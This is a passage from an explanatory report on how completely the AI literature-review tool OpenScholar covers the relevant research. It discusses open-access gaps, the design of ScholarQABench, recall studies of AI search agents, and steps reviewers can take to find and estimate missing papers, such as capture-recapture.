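| Search only PubMed | 88.6% |
| Search only the last 20 years | 77.1% |
| Exclude studies with fewer than 100 people | 52.3% |
| Search only the last 10 years | 46.2% |
| Use only the largest trial | 15.6% |

According to *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, which summarizes this line of research, searching only PubMed is relatively safe, and excluding unpublished or non-English studies rarely changes a review's result. Limiting the search by date or excluding small trials is more likely to change it.

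Limiting a review to open-access papers is somewhat like limiting it by date, because older papers are much more likely to be paywalled. It may also remove a similar share of studies, at least in fields where about half of papers are closed. This is a reason to expect more trouble from it than from searching only PubMed. The similarity is limited because many recent papers are closed and some old ones are free.

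Unpublished studies are another useful comparison because reviewers can easily miss relevant ones too. *Grey literature in systematic reviews* examined eight meta-analyses in child health that included such studies. Leaving them out made a negligible difference in four cases and a large one in three, but never changed whether the result was statistically significant. The eighth included only unpublished studies, so without them it would have had no estimate.

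The number of studies again seems to matter. A meta-analysis of vitamin C for the common cold included 29 studies, and removing two unpublished ones left the estimate at 0.95. A meta-analysis of flu drugs for children included only two studies, and removing the unpublished one changed the estimated reduction in risk from 13 to 16 percentage points.

Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of research. They found that leaving out unpublished data led to exaggerated treatment effects in only a minority of reviews. Publication bias is a reason to expect such exaggeration. Paywalled papers were published in journals, so there is less reason to expect their results to differ from those of open papers in one consistent direction.

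Conventional reviews often leave out relevant papers too, so an OpenScholar review is not unusual merely because it has gaps. *Restrictions and their reporting in systematic reviews of effectiveness* (Helbach, Pieper and colleagues, 2022) examined 535 reviews and found that 46.4% restricted the languages they would include. Only 3.2% of those gave a reason. But a language restriction usually removes only a few papers, with a median of two among the reviews that reported the number.

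### The claim of systematic bias

Wingfield and Wingfield (2025) make a stronger claim than most of this evidence supports. In *The hidden cost of open access*, a commentary in the *South African Journal of Science*, they argue that AI tools depend almost entirely on open-access literature, which creates "a systematic bias in how knowledge is represented". They fear that reviews will leave out or understate key findings from subscription journals, and that this could distort whole lines of research.

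The commentary is largely right about OpenScholar if "represented" refers to which journals, fields and years supply the evidence. OpenScholar's full texts are skewed towards biomedicine over history and towards recent papers over old ones. The commentary also implies that reviews will reach distorted conclusions, but it has no data comparing reviews with and without paywalled papers. The comparisons of effect sizes are mixed, and in the Balkan review the average barely changed.

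Wingfield and Wingfield also warn that AI tools will fall back on lower-quality free sources, including predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. The quality comparisons give little reason to distrust open-access papers in general, but they do not rule out a problem with predatory journals, because an average over many journals can hide a few very bad ones.

They also argue that if researchers cite what AI tools show them, paywalled papers will get fewer citations and become even less visible. OpenScholar's ranking could contribute to this feedback loop. Nobody has shown that the loop has begun, and it would take years to appear in the citation record.

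Their best-supported point is that fees limit who can publish openly. Leading international journals often charge more than 40,000–60,000 rand per article, about a quarter to a third of the 175,000 rand a year that South Africa's national research funder gives a doctoral student. Yet authors can often deposit a free copy without paying, and papers from the poorest countries are less often closed than those from rich ones. Fees may still cause well-funded laboratories to be overrepresented in OpenScholar's answers, but this would bias an estimate only if those laboratories also get different results from others.

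## What tests show about completeness

Nobody appears to have measured what share of the relevant papers an OpenScholar answer includes. Its developers tested the quality of its answers on a set of questions called ScholarQABench, and other researchers have measured how many relevant papers similar AI tools find. One of those tests, from November 2026, ran the same tools with and without a university library login, so it is the most direct evidence of how much paywalls limit what an AI search finds.

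### The questions in ScholarQABench

Asai and colleagues report that ScholarQABench has 2,967 expert-written questions in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. A good answer to any of them should need several papers.

| Set | Questions | What the experts wrote | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | Questions, and lists of points that a good answer should make | Correctness and citations |
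| Biomedicine | 1,451 | Questions only | Citations |
| Neuroscience | 1,308 | Questions only | Citations |
| Computer science, physics and biomedicine | 108 | Questions and full answers | Citations, and ratings by experts and by software |

The test has no model answers for 93% of its questions, so for those it can check only whether the citations support the text. The preprint's abstract mentions 208 long-form answers, a number that seems to combine the 108 full answers with the 100 lists of points.

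People with doctorates wrote the questions in the computer science set. For each question, two other experts searched Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar for about 40 minutes and listed the points a correct answer should contain, marking each as "must-have" or "nice-to-have". They could revise their lists, which average 4.4 points, after reading answers from four AI services. A language model compares each answer with the list, and this comparison determines 60% of the correctness score, with must-have points counting double. The other 40% depends on general features such as length and the presence of citations. An answer can make every point on the list while citing only a handful of papers, so it can score high even if it misses many of the relevant papers.

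Six experts wrote the biomedicine and neuroscience questions. They picked papers in their own area and wrote up to ten questions inspired by each. They also estimated whether a person would need to examine one, ten, a hundred or more than a thousand papers to answer each question. Those estimates would help judge completeness, but the scoring does not use them.

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the 108 full answers. They searched for papers without AI tools and took 56 minutes per answer on average.

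ScholarQABench also includes three older datasets whose questions can each be answered from a single paper. Two of them, SciFact and PubMedQA, use claims and questions based on PubMed abstracts. A system with only abstracts can answer these correctly, so OpenScholar's good scores on them barely measure the effect of missing full texts. The third, QASA, covers papers in artificial intelligence, a field where free copies are common.

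### What the experts preferred

Asai and colleagues had 16 experts compare AI answers with the human answers to the 108 questions. Twelve of the 16 had written some of the answers themselves, but nobody judged a question of their own. They also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including coverage:

- **1:** The answer lacks several core lines of research, or deals mostly with one.
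- **2:** It covers some key aspects but misses significant lines of research.
- **3:** It discusses several representative papers and gives a satisfactory overview.
- **4:** It discusses a variety of representative papers and may miss a few minor areas.
- **5:** It covers a diverse range of papers and viewpoints.

The same score also reflects depth, or whether the answer gives enough information to understand each point. "Coverage" here therefore describes a reader's impression of an answer rather than the collection itself.

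The figures in this table come from the 2024 preprint:

| | Preferred to the human answer | Tie | Coverage score | Difference from the human answers | Average words | Papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 4.38 | +0.9 | 716 | 9.8 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51% | 12% | 4.30 | +0.7 | 579 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o without any search | 32% | 14% | 4.06 | −0.2 | 281 | 3.8 |
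| Human answers | – | – | – | – | 290 | 6.0 |

The February 2026 announcements repeat the main result with some different details. The University of Washington gives the 51% figure and describes a benchmark of 3,000 questions and 250 long answers. Nature Asia says OpenScholar was more helpful on around 50% to 70% of questions. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports 51% and 70%, but with average lengths of 706 and 1,447 words for the AI answers and 424 for the human ones. Since the percentages did not change, the published paper probably relies on the same ratings, and the team may have counted words differently. The article also mistakes ScholarQABench for a second version of OpenScholar. The 70% figure is for OpenScholar with GPT-4o.

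Longer answers may look more complete, so Asai and colleagues checked whether length explained the preference. For 50 of the questions, they had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to about 333 words. Experts preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone doesn't explain the preference.

The experts' comments suggest that content mattered more than organization or citations. In a sample of 59 explanations, coverage was the most common reason for a preference (29%), ahead of relevance (23%), organization (12%) and citations (9%).

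### Why these scores do not measure recall

ScholarQABench doesn't have the list of relevant papers needed to calculate recall. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison. In that time, a specialist may notice that a famous paper is missing, but probably wouldn't notice the absence of twenty obscure ones.

The human answers are also a weak standard for completeness. Writers had about an hour per answer and cited six papers on average. Suppose 80 papers are relevant to a question. A human answer that cites six of them has a recall of 7.5%, and an OpenScholar answer that cites 22 has a recall of 27.5%. The OpenScholar answer is much broader and might earn a 5 for coverage, though it omits 58 of the 80 papers.

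The coverage scores seem to measure something other than completeness. Experts rated the same human answers at about 4.3 when they read them next to answers from GPT-4o without search, but at about 3.5 next to answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o. They seem to have judged coverage partly by comparison with the other answers. OpenScholar's small model cited more than twice as many papers as the GPT-4o version but scored slightly lower. The shortened answers averaged 4.6 for coverage, no worse than the full-length ones, with less than half the words.

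Asai and colleagues also had a language model rate coverage. Its scores for OpenScholar's answers hardly correlated with the experts' (0.10 and 0.15), though most disagreements were between neighbouring scores such as 4 and 5.

The preprint reports "citation recall", the share of statements in an answer that have adequate supporting citations. The term is easy to misread as a measure of completeness, but an answer that cites one paper and describes it accurately would have perfect citation recall.

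The experts said that OpenScholar's papers were occasionally outdated or less relevant than more representative work, and Asai and colleagues list this among the system's limitations.

#### The fields and papers the test leaves out

ScholarQABench contains no questions from the social sciences or from most branches of engineering. Asai and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other fields, "particularly those with more restricted access to paper data". The caution is justified because the developers tested OpenScholar mostly in fields where its collection is strongest.

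Even in the fields it covers, the test does not compare OpenScholar with a system that can read paywalled papers. It includes PaperQA2, another AI system for literature reviews, which comes without a collection of papers. Asai and colleagues therefore supplied it with PDFs that they found through their own search and through Semantic Scholar. They had no access to "private or license-protected papers" and acknowledge in a footnote that this may have limited PaperQA2's performance.

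On the computer science questions, PaperQA2 scored 45.6 for correctness, while OpenScholar scored 51.1 with its small model and 57.7 with GPT-4o. The scores are a reasonable comparison of how well the systems use open papers, but they don't show which would do better for a reviewer with good library access, who could give PaperQA2 paywalled PDFs.

### The same tools with and without a library login

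In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a list of the papers that a search should find, which ScholarQABench lacks. The list came from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. The reviewers searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of two meteorological societies for that exact phrase and ended up with 102 articles from 1968 to 2023. Only 18 of these discuss the plume at any length, and the other 84 mention it in passing.

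Five general-purpose AI tools received the same instructions to find articles that contain the phrase and give evidence that it appears in each. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 42 of the 102 articles, and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode found 40. Gemini's equivalent named 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found 15, and Claude's web version found seven. Together, the five tools found 57. Of the 18 substantial articles, each tool found between four and twelve.

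Al Kalbani and colleagues then had each of the two coding agents search twice, once without a library login and once after the lead author had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. The agents could use that login because they run on the user's own computer and can use the user's browser.

| | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
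| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 articles on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Articles from before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Articles from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Codex found nearly twice as many articles as before, and Claude Code found more than five times as many. Wiley journals published 32 of the 40 additional articles that Codex found and 41 of the 64 that Claude Code found.

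#### What the login changed

A library login opens subscription databases such as Web of Science and makes paywalled articles readable. In this test, it also let the agents into websites that had blocked them as automated visitors. Al Kalbani and colleagues write that they cannot separate the effect of subscription access from the effect of lifting the blocks, but their numbers put a limit on how much the extra database contributed.

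Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords. It returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", whereas Google Scholar, which searches full texts and needs no subscription, returned 183. Web of Science can therefore account for at most 11 of Codex's 40 extra articles (about a quarter) and 11 of Claude Code's 64 (about a sixth), unless the agents also searched it for related terms.

The rest came from readable full text, from getting past blocks, or from chance differences between runs. Blocks clearly mattered in some cases. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The website did not block Codex, which found eight. This block explains at most 11 of Claude Code's 64 extra articles, but other publishers may have blocked it too.

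With a subscription, Codex still missed 20 articles and Claude Code missed 23. Part of the reason may be that the journal *Weather*, which published 35 of the 102 articles, offers its issues from before about 2005 only as scanned images, which software cannot search for a phrase.

#### How far the result applies to OpenScholar

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested general-purpose tools and state that they did not compare them with specialized ones such as OpenScholar. OpenScholar cannot use a library login, so it cannot match the agents' gain from 42 to 82 articles with one. In other ways, it may do better than the agents did without a login. Website blocks don't affect most of its search because it searches stored texts, and it can use abstracts of articles it cannot read in full.

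However, those abstracts would help little with this task. If Web of Science finds the phrase in the titles, abstracts or keywords of only 11 papers, about 90 of the 102 articles use it only in the body. OpenScholar matches passages by meaning, so it might still retrieve an abstract that describes the weather pattern under another name, but the abstract would not show that the article uses the term.

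Full text also matters less for an ordinary review than this test suggests. Someone who wants to know what causes Spanish plumes needs the 18 substantial articles far more than the 84 passing mentions, and substantial articles are more likely to name their subject in the abstract. The test better reflects the value of full text for questions about details, such as which studies used a certain instrument or reported a certain side effect.

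The test was also small, with one topic and one run per condition. Chance may account for some of the gains, but it is unlikely to explain such large improvements in both agents.

### Recall of AI search tools against finished reviews

Other studies have tested AI search tools the way Bramer and colleagues tested databases, mostly by checking whether the tools find the papers included in finished reviews.

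Elicit is a useful comparison for OpenScholar because both depend on Semantic Scholar. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested Elicit's paid version on four finished reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of the included studies on average, and the original searches found 94.5%. The original searches scored below 100% partly because Elicit found some eligible studies they had missed.

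Elicit was much more selective than the original searches: 41.8% of the records it returned belonged in the review, compared with 7.55% for the searches. These averages imply that for every 100 studies that belonged in a review, Elicit returned roughly 95 records and the original searches about 1,250. People doing a systematic review accept a thousand irrelevant records to avoid missing relevant studies. Elicit's list was short and easier to read, but incomplete.

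In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) put four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure to ChatGPT-5, Elicit, two other AI tools and PubMed, and kept the ten highest-ranked results of each query. Four systematic reviews on the same questions had included 59 studies, and 26 of these appeared in none of the tools' results. In a separate test, they asked ChatGPT-5 for as many clinical studies as each review contained, and its lists overlapped with the reviews by 42%. The listed studies that weren't in the reviews may still have been good, since reviewers also exclude good studies that don't fit their criteria.

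"Deep research" agents, which run many searches before writing a report, still miss many relevant papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents looked for papers from before 2005 on how a heart protein binds calcium. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, missed about half of the papers that experts had selected. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent in the main test found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. The best of three newer agents found 25%, mainly because the newer agents listed more papers.

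*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarizes 18 studies of 22 search tools from a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Source | Tool | Papers to find | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder | Elicit Pro | Studies in four reviews | 39.5% on average (25.5–69.2%) |
| Di Febo and colleagues | Five tools together, ten results per query | 59 studies in four cardiology reviews | 56% |
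| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Expert-selected papers from before 2005 | About half (37–74% in five runs) |
| *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* | GPT-5.5 | The same papers | 39% |
| *TaxoBench* | Best agent in the main test | Papers that experts had cited | 21% |
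| Adam | 22 tools | Varied | Median of 17% (0–97%) |

The low median of 17% comes from studies published by October 2025, many of which must have tested tools that are now out of date. The range from 0% to 97% suggests that the result depends heavily on the tool and the task. Recall of 20–50% seems a fair expectation for a single AI search without special preparation. No separate results for OpenScholar are available from these comparisons, so its recall could be higher or lower.

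### Coverage or ranking

A reviewer needs to know whether a tool misses papers mostly because they are missing from its collection or because its search and ranking fail to find them, since a better question can fix only a search failure. Most of the recall studies did not record why each paper was missed, but several contain clues.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents a system for automated meta-analysis, is a rare case that reports why studies were missed. The system found five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. Its search did not identify the sixth, and it could not download the PDF of the seventh. Two misses are too few to generalize from.

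In the heart-protein test, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the same search five times. Its worst run found 37% of the papers and its best found 74%. At least 74% could therefore be found, so at least 37 of the 63 percentage points that the worst run missed were search failures rather than gaps in the collection.

*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) changed only the query, not the database. A language model wrote PubMed searches for 81 finished reviews, and these found 62% of the target studies on average. When better instructions made the model first identify the patients, treatments and outcomes, recall rose to 87%, and the number of searches that found nothing fell from 18 to three.

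These results can be set beside the weather test by asking what share of the missing papers each change recovered:

| Test | Missed at first | What changed | Share of the missing papers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather review, Codex | 60 of 102 articles | Library login | 67% |
| Weather review, Claude Code | 87 of 102 articles | Library login | 74% |
| PubMed searches for 81 reviews | 38% of studies | Better query | 66% |
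| Heart protein, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of papers in the worst run | Another run of the same search | At least 59% |

Access was the main obstacle in the weather test, where the tools had to find a phrase in the body of an article. In the PubMed test, the database already had a record of nearly everything and the title or abstract was enough to recognize a relevant study, so the main obstacle was the query. A typical medical question resembles the PubMed test in this respect, while a question about a detail resembles the weather test.

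Search and ranking probably explain most of the shortfall for Elicit and the cardiology tools. Elicit searches a large index of abstracts that probably includes nearly all published clinical trials. PubMed, one of the five cardiology tools, surely lists most of the 59 studies, but Di Febo and colleagues looked only at the first ten results of each query.

Coverage matters more outside mainstream medical journals. Semantic Scholar covers disciplines less evenly than OpenAlex does, according to slides from the EPPI Centre, a British evidence-review group. *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* reported a November 2024 test in which several AI platforms together found most of the relevant papers that had a DOI, the standard identifier for journal articles. They missed reports without a DOI, which article indexes often don't list. The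 platforms also found a smaller share of the relevant studies for a review of observational research, perhaps because such studies are harder to describe in a query.

#### Which limit applies to OpenScholar

OpenScholar is also limited by the number of papers that fit into an answer. Asai and colleagues found that giving the language model ten passages instead of five improved correctness. With more than ten, an untrained small model got worse, while their trained model performed well with up to 20. Giving the model more of the collection is therefore not an easy remedy.

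*MetaSyn* (2026), a test based on published meta-analyses, suggests that this limit comes from how a system uses its search results. Systems that retrieved papers from a fixed pool, as OpenScholar mostly does, tended to produce broader lists of evidence, while deep research agents produced shorter, more precise ones. *MetaSyn* also reports that whether a system got the direction of the conclusion right varied separately from how much of the evidence it found.

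The number of relevant papers determines whether the collection or the length of the answer limits the number of citations. By the earlier estimate for biomedicine, the collection holds 52 of every 100 relevant articles, in full or as abstracts, if half the free papers were obtained. OpenScholar with GPT-4o cites about ten papers. If a question has more than about 19 relevant papers, the collection holds more than ten of them, so adding the missing ones would not by itself make the list of citations longer. The small model cites about 22 papers, so its threshold is about 42 relevant papers.

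Below these thresholds, gaps in the collection can directly reduce the number of relevant papers in an answer. Suppose only four trials exist, as in the median Cochrane meta-analysis. OpenScholar has room to cite all four, but on this estimate the collection would hold about two.

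## How to test a review for missing papers

A user can find out what a particular OpenScholar review has missed by comparing it with a list of papers they already know and with a separate search, since published averages don't show what is missing from an individual review. The list is a fair test only if the user writes it before reading OpenScholar's answer.

### Decide how complete the review must be

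In a 2026 talk on AI tools for evidence reviews, Flemyng advised reviewers to decide what performance is acceptable from the potential impact of errors and the amount of human oversight. For OpenScholar, this could mean:

| Use of the review | Effect of a missing paper | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to a subject | Usually small | A short list of essential papers |
| Background section of a research article | The author may overlook a conflicting result | The list, one independent search, and the references of the main papers |
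| Claim that nobody has studied something | One paper can refute the claim | A search of full texts, citation searching and a question to a specialist |
| Average effect or medical decision | Any paper may change the result | Every step below, with OpenScholar as a supplement to a conventional search |

Reviewers should write the standard down at this point. It is tempting to lower it later, when the remaining papers are hard to get.

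### List the essential papers

The next step is to list ten to twenty papers that any good review of the subject would cite. A textbook, a clinical guideline or a colleague in the field can supply most of them.

An earlier systematic review is a convenient source of test papers, but Tay (2025), in *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*, warns that it often makes the test too easy. Some AI tools follow citations, so they find the review and then collect the other papers from its reference list. This matters less for OpenScholar, which doesn't follow citations. But its ranking favours highly cited work, so a list of famous papers would make its coverage look better than it is. The list should therefore include some papers that are recent, old, paywalled or rarely cited.

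A single answer cites too few papers to cover a list of twenty, so the reviewer should ask several narrower questions and combine the citations. If OpenScholar then cites 12 of 20 essential papers, its recall on the list is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. A list this short can reveal a serious gap but can't measure recall precisely. Which papers are missing may matter more than how many, especially if one is the largest trial on the subject.

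### Check which papers are free to read

Unpaywall and OpenAlex both show whether a paper is free to read if the user enters its DOI. The reviewer should record each essential paper's access status and year, and whether OpenScholar cited it.

If six of the eight missing papers are paywalled, compared with three of the twelve that OpenScholar cited, paywalls are a likely reason the papers are missing. If most of the missing papers are free, the reviewer should check their dates and languages first, then the wording of the questions.

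Both services show a paper's current status, so a paper that was under embargo when Ai2 gathered the texts may now be listed as free.

### Search independently

The reviewer then searches for the same subject in Google Scholar or a subscription index such as Scopus or Web of Science. AMSTAR, a checklist for judging systematic reviews, requires reviewers to search at least two electronic sources, state their search terms, check the references of the studies they found, and consult other sources such as textbooks or experts. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 8* (Lewin, Oxman and colleagues, 2009) reproduces the checklist. OpenScholar draws on three sources, but its answer alone would not meet AMSTAR's requirements.

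A few precautions make the second search a better test:

- **Write the query from the research question**, not from the papers that OpenScholar cited.
- **Don't filter for free full text**, because the filter would remove the papers that OpenScholar is most likely to lack.
- **Avoid tools built on Semantic Scholar**, such as Elicit, because they probably share some of OpenScholar's gaps.
- **Apply the same test of relevance** to the papers from both searches.

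Google Scholar searches full texts, so it suits questions about details that abstracts omit. But it shows at most 1,000 records per search, as Rethlefsen and Page (2022) point out in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*. A broad query may match many more, so the reviewer should split it into narrower ones.

The second search will miss papers too. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together found 96% of the relevant references across a set of reviews, but that an individual review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its relevant references.

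### Follow citations in both directions

Citation searching can find papers whose titles and abstracts don't match the query. The reviewer checks the reference lists of relevant papers and looks for later papers that cite them. The reviewer has to do this outside OpenScholar, because its stored texts have no reference lists. One option is OpenAlex, a free catalogue. It records the connections between works, according to Young and Premji's review for librarians, *OpenAlex* (2025).

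The choice of starting papers affects what a citation search finds. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, a simulation with OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, started from papers that reviews had cited in their background and methods sections, but it predicts better results from starting with studies that the reviews had included. For an OpenScholar review, the starting set should include relevant papers from the independent search. Some groups of researchers mostly cite one another, so if OpenScholar missed a whole group, following only its citations might miss the group again.

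*Modular literature review*, a project on health policy, ran 29 extra searches to check its work and found 25 records. Fifteen did not meet the criteria and two were already in the dataset. Four were in the reference lists of eligible articles, so citation searching would have found them. The other four would probably have been missed without the extra searches.

### Find out why each paper is missing

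By now the reviewer has a list of relevant papers that OpenScholar did not cite. There are four possible causes, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | Sign in the dataset or search logs | Sign from questions alone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent from the collection | No record in the version used | OpenScholar does not cite the paper even when the question contains its title | Read the paper and add it by hand |
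| Present only as an abstract | The record's label is abstract-only | OpenScholar gives the main result but no details from the body | Get the full text |
| Present but not retrieved | A record exists, but none of its passages is among the candidates | OpenScholar cites the paper when the question uses the paper's own terms | Reword or divide the question |
| Retrieved but not used | A passage is among the candidates, but the answer does not cite it | Same as for a paper that OpenScholar did not retrieve | Ask a narrower question or give the model more passages |

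The quickest first check is to apply the filters described earlier. A paper from 1965, a paper in Portuguese or a paper from 2025 will not have a full-text record in the collection, so its full text needs no further check.

For other papers, the most reliable check is to look for the paper's Semantic Scholar identifier in the peS2o files. Searching for an exact title is less reliable. *Rapid reviews* had to match thousands of references to PubMed and found that small typographical differences often made exact searches fail. It used software that accepts close matches and compares authors, dates and journals as well as titles.

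Someone without the collection's files can test for a paper by asking OpenScholar a question that includes the paper's title. Asai and colleagues attached the title to every passage, so the paper's passages should rank highly if the collection has them. A citation shows that OpenScholar can find the paper, though it may have come from a live search instead of the collection. If OpenScholar doesn't cite the paper, the collection probably lacks it, but this is weaker evidence than a search of the files.

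The next question should be about a detail that appears only in the body of the paper, such as the number of dropouts. If OpenScholar gives the number and cites the right paper, it had some of the full text. If it can give just the main finding, it probably had only the abstract.

A paper can be missing for two reasons at once. One of the four records that *Modular literature review* almost missed was an article with the relevant outcomes in its full text but not its abstract. If a collection held only that abstract, rewording the question might bring up the paper but not the outcomes.

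Only someone who runs OpenScholar on their own machine and saves the candidate passages can tell whether it retrieved a paper and then left it out. If the paper's best passage ranked 13th and the model received ten, giving it a few more would include the paper. If the best passage ranked 90th, the question probably needs rewording. If the passage was among the ten and the answer doesn't mention it, the reviewer should check whether it contradicts the answer. Leaving out contrary evidence that the model received would be a more serious fault than a gap in the collection.

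Counting how many missing papers are absent from the collection, and how many are there but weren't retrieved, shows which remedy is worth the effort. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* looked for 2,014 trials from 105 reviews in MEDLINE and found 1,456. The best search filter it tested retrieved 1,422 of those. MEDLINE therefore lacked 558 trials and the filter missed 34, so even a perfect filter would have recovered just 6% of the 592 missing trials. An OpenScholar user who finds a similar pattern would gain more by searching elsewhere than by rewording questions.

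If retrieval is the main problem, another option is to separate the search from the writing. *Medea*, an AI agent for drug discovery, searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex itself, screens the results for relevance and then uses OpenScholar to write a report from the selected papers. This can find papers that OpenScholar's own search overlooks. But Medea's search collects abstracts, so it does not supply missing full texts.

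### Estimate how many papers both searches missed

Reviewers can estimate how many relevant papers exist using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have tags, the first batch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

Suppose OpenScholar finds 40 relevant papers over several questions. An independent database search finds 60, and 24 papers are in both sets. OpenScholar has found 24 of the database's 60 papers, or 40%. If those 60 are typical of all relevant papers, OpenScholar has found about 40% of the total:

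estimated total = 40 × 60 / 24 = 100

OpenScholar's recall is then about 40%, and the database's is about 60%. Together they found 40 + 60 − 24 = 76 different papers, so about 24 remain unfound. (It is a coincidence that this equals the overlap.)

The estimate is uncertain because the overlap is partly due to chance. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, recommend a version of the formula that works better for small numbers:

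estimated total = (40 + 1) × (60 + 1) / (24 + 1) − 1 = 99

The variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 117 papers. OpenScholar's recall could therefore be from 34% to 49%, and 5 to 41 papers could remain unfound.

Spoor and colleagues tried the method on reports of randomized trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a MEDLINE search with a hand search of the issues from 1984 to 1994. They estimated that there were 160 reports in total and that the two searches together had missed about two.

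#### When the estimate is too low

The method assumes that a paper's chance of being in one set does not depend on whether it is in the other. This was plausible for *Diabetic Medicine* because people overlooked some articles, while MEDLINE missed others due to poor indexing or abstracts that did not describe the study design.

The estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same papers. Suppose the true total is 150, and 50 are in regional journals that neither search covers. Among the other 100, OpenScholar finds 40, the database finds 60, and both find 24. The formula again gives 100, because the 50 papers in regional journals affect none of these three numbers. OpenScholar's real recall is 40/150, or 27%.

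This error occurs even when some papers are only harder, not impossible, for both searches to find, for example because they use unusual terms or have no abstract. Since this is common, reviewers should usually treat the estimated total as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum. The opposite error can occur if papers that one search finds are less likely to be in the other, which makes the overlap too small and the estimated total too high.

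Paywalls do not distort the estimate if they affect only OpenScholar. As long as the database search is equally likely to find open and paywalled papers, its 60 papers are still a fair sample. If the reviewer filters the database for free papers, both searches will miss the paywalled ones and the estimate will be too low.

A third source can expose this problem. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, applied the method to articles on the quality of trauma care. MEDLINE and Embase together had 174 articles, and the estimated total was 186 (confidence interval 180 to 194). Adding a third database, CINAHL, raised the estimate to 236. This was far outside the earlier interval, which accounts for chance but not for the databases' tendency to miss the same articles.

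With three or more sources, the estimated number of missing articles also depends on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a case in which one model gave an estimate of 82 and another gave 127. A reviewer should therefore report a range and name the method.

### Compare the open-access shares

The same papers can show whether OpenScholar has favoured open-access work. Suppose the reviewer looks up the access status of all 76 papers:

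| | Papers | Open access | Paywalled | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Independent search | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| In both | 24 | 18 | 6 | 75% |

Three-quarters of OpenScholar's papers are open access, compared with half of those in the independent search. More directly, OpenScholar found 18 of the 30 open-access papers in that search (60%) but only 6 of the 30 paywalled ones (20%). The difference of 40 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 63, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

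Applying the first formula to each group gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50 open papers and 10 × 30 / 6 = 50 paywalled ones. The total is still 100, although OpenScholar was three times as likely to find an open paper as a paywalled one.

The difference may be due to the papers' age rather than the paywall. The reviewer can check this by comparing open and paywalled papers from the same years. A similar share of open papers in the review and the independent search is reassuring only if the search did not favour open papers too.

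The conclusion may still be right despite the skew in access. To check, the reviewer should read the 24 paywalled papers that the database found and OpenScholar missed, and compare their results with those of the papers OpenScholar cited. The reviewer should do the same with the 12 open papers that OpenScholar missed.

### Report the restriction

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard checklist for reporting systematic reviews. *PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) adds a more detailed checklist for reporting the search, intended for all fields and for related types of review, such as scoping reviews. Both cover what to report, so a reviewer can complete every item and still have searched badly.

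| What to report about OpenScholar | PRISMA-S item | PRISMA 2020 item |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the software and of the collection | 1 | 6 |
| Questions, exactly as entered | 8 | 7 |
| Limits on access, language and date, with reasons | 9 | 7 |
| Any citation searching | 5 | 6 |
| Date of each search | 13 | 6 |
| Number of papers from each source | 15 | 16a |
| Possible effect of the limits on the findings | – | 23c |

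The restrictions built into OpenScholar's collection affect a search just as a filter would. These limits are the easiest item to overlook when reporting the search, because the user has not selected any filter. Rethlefsen and colleagues want reviewers to describe and justify every limit, since limits can easily bias a search.

The search date can also mislead. Rethlefsen and colleagues say that the last search should ideally be less than six months before publication. A reviewer who used OpenScholar in December 2026 could report a recent search date, even though the stored papers end in October 2024. The review should give both dates.

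A reviewer could describe the restriction like this:

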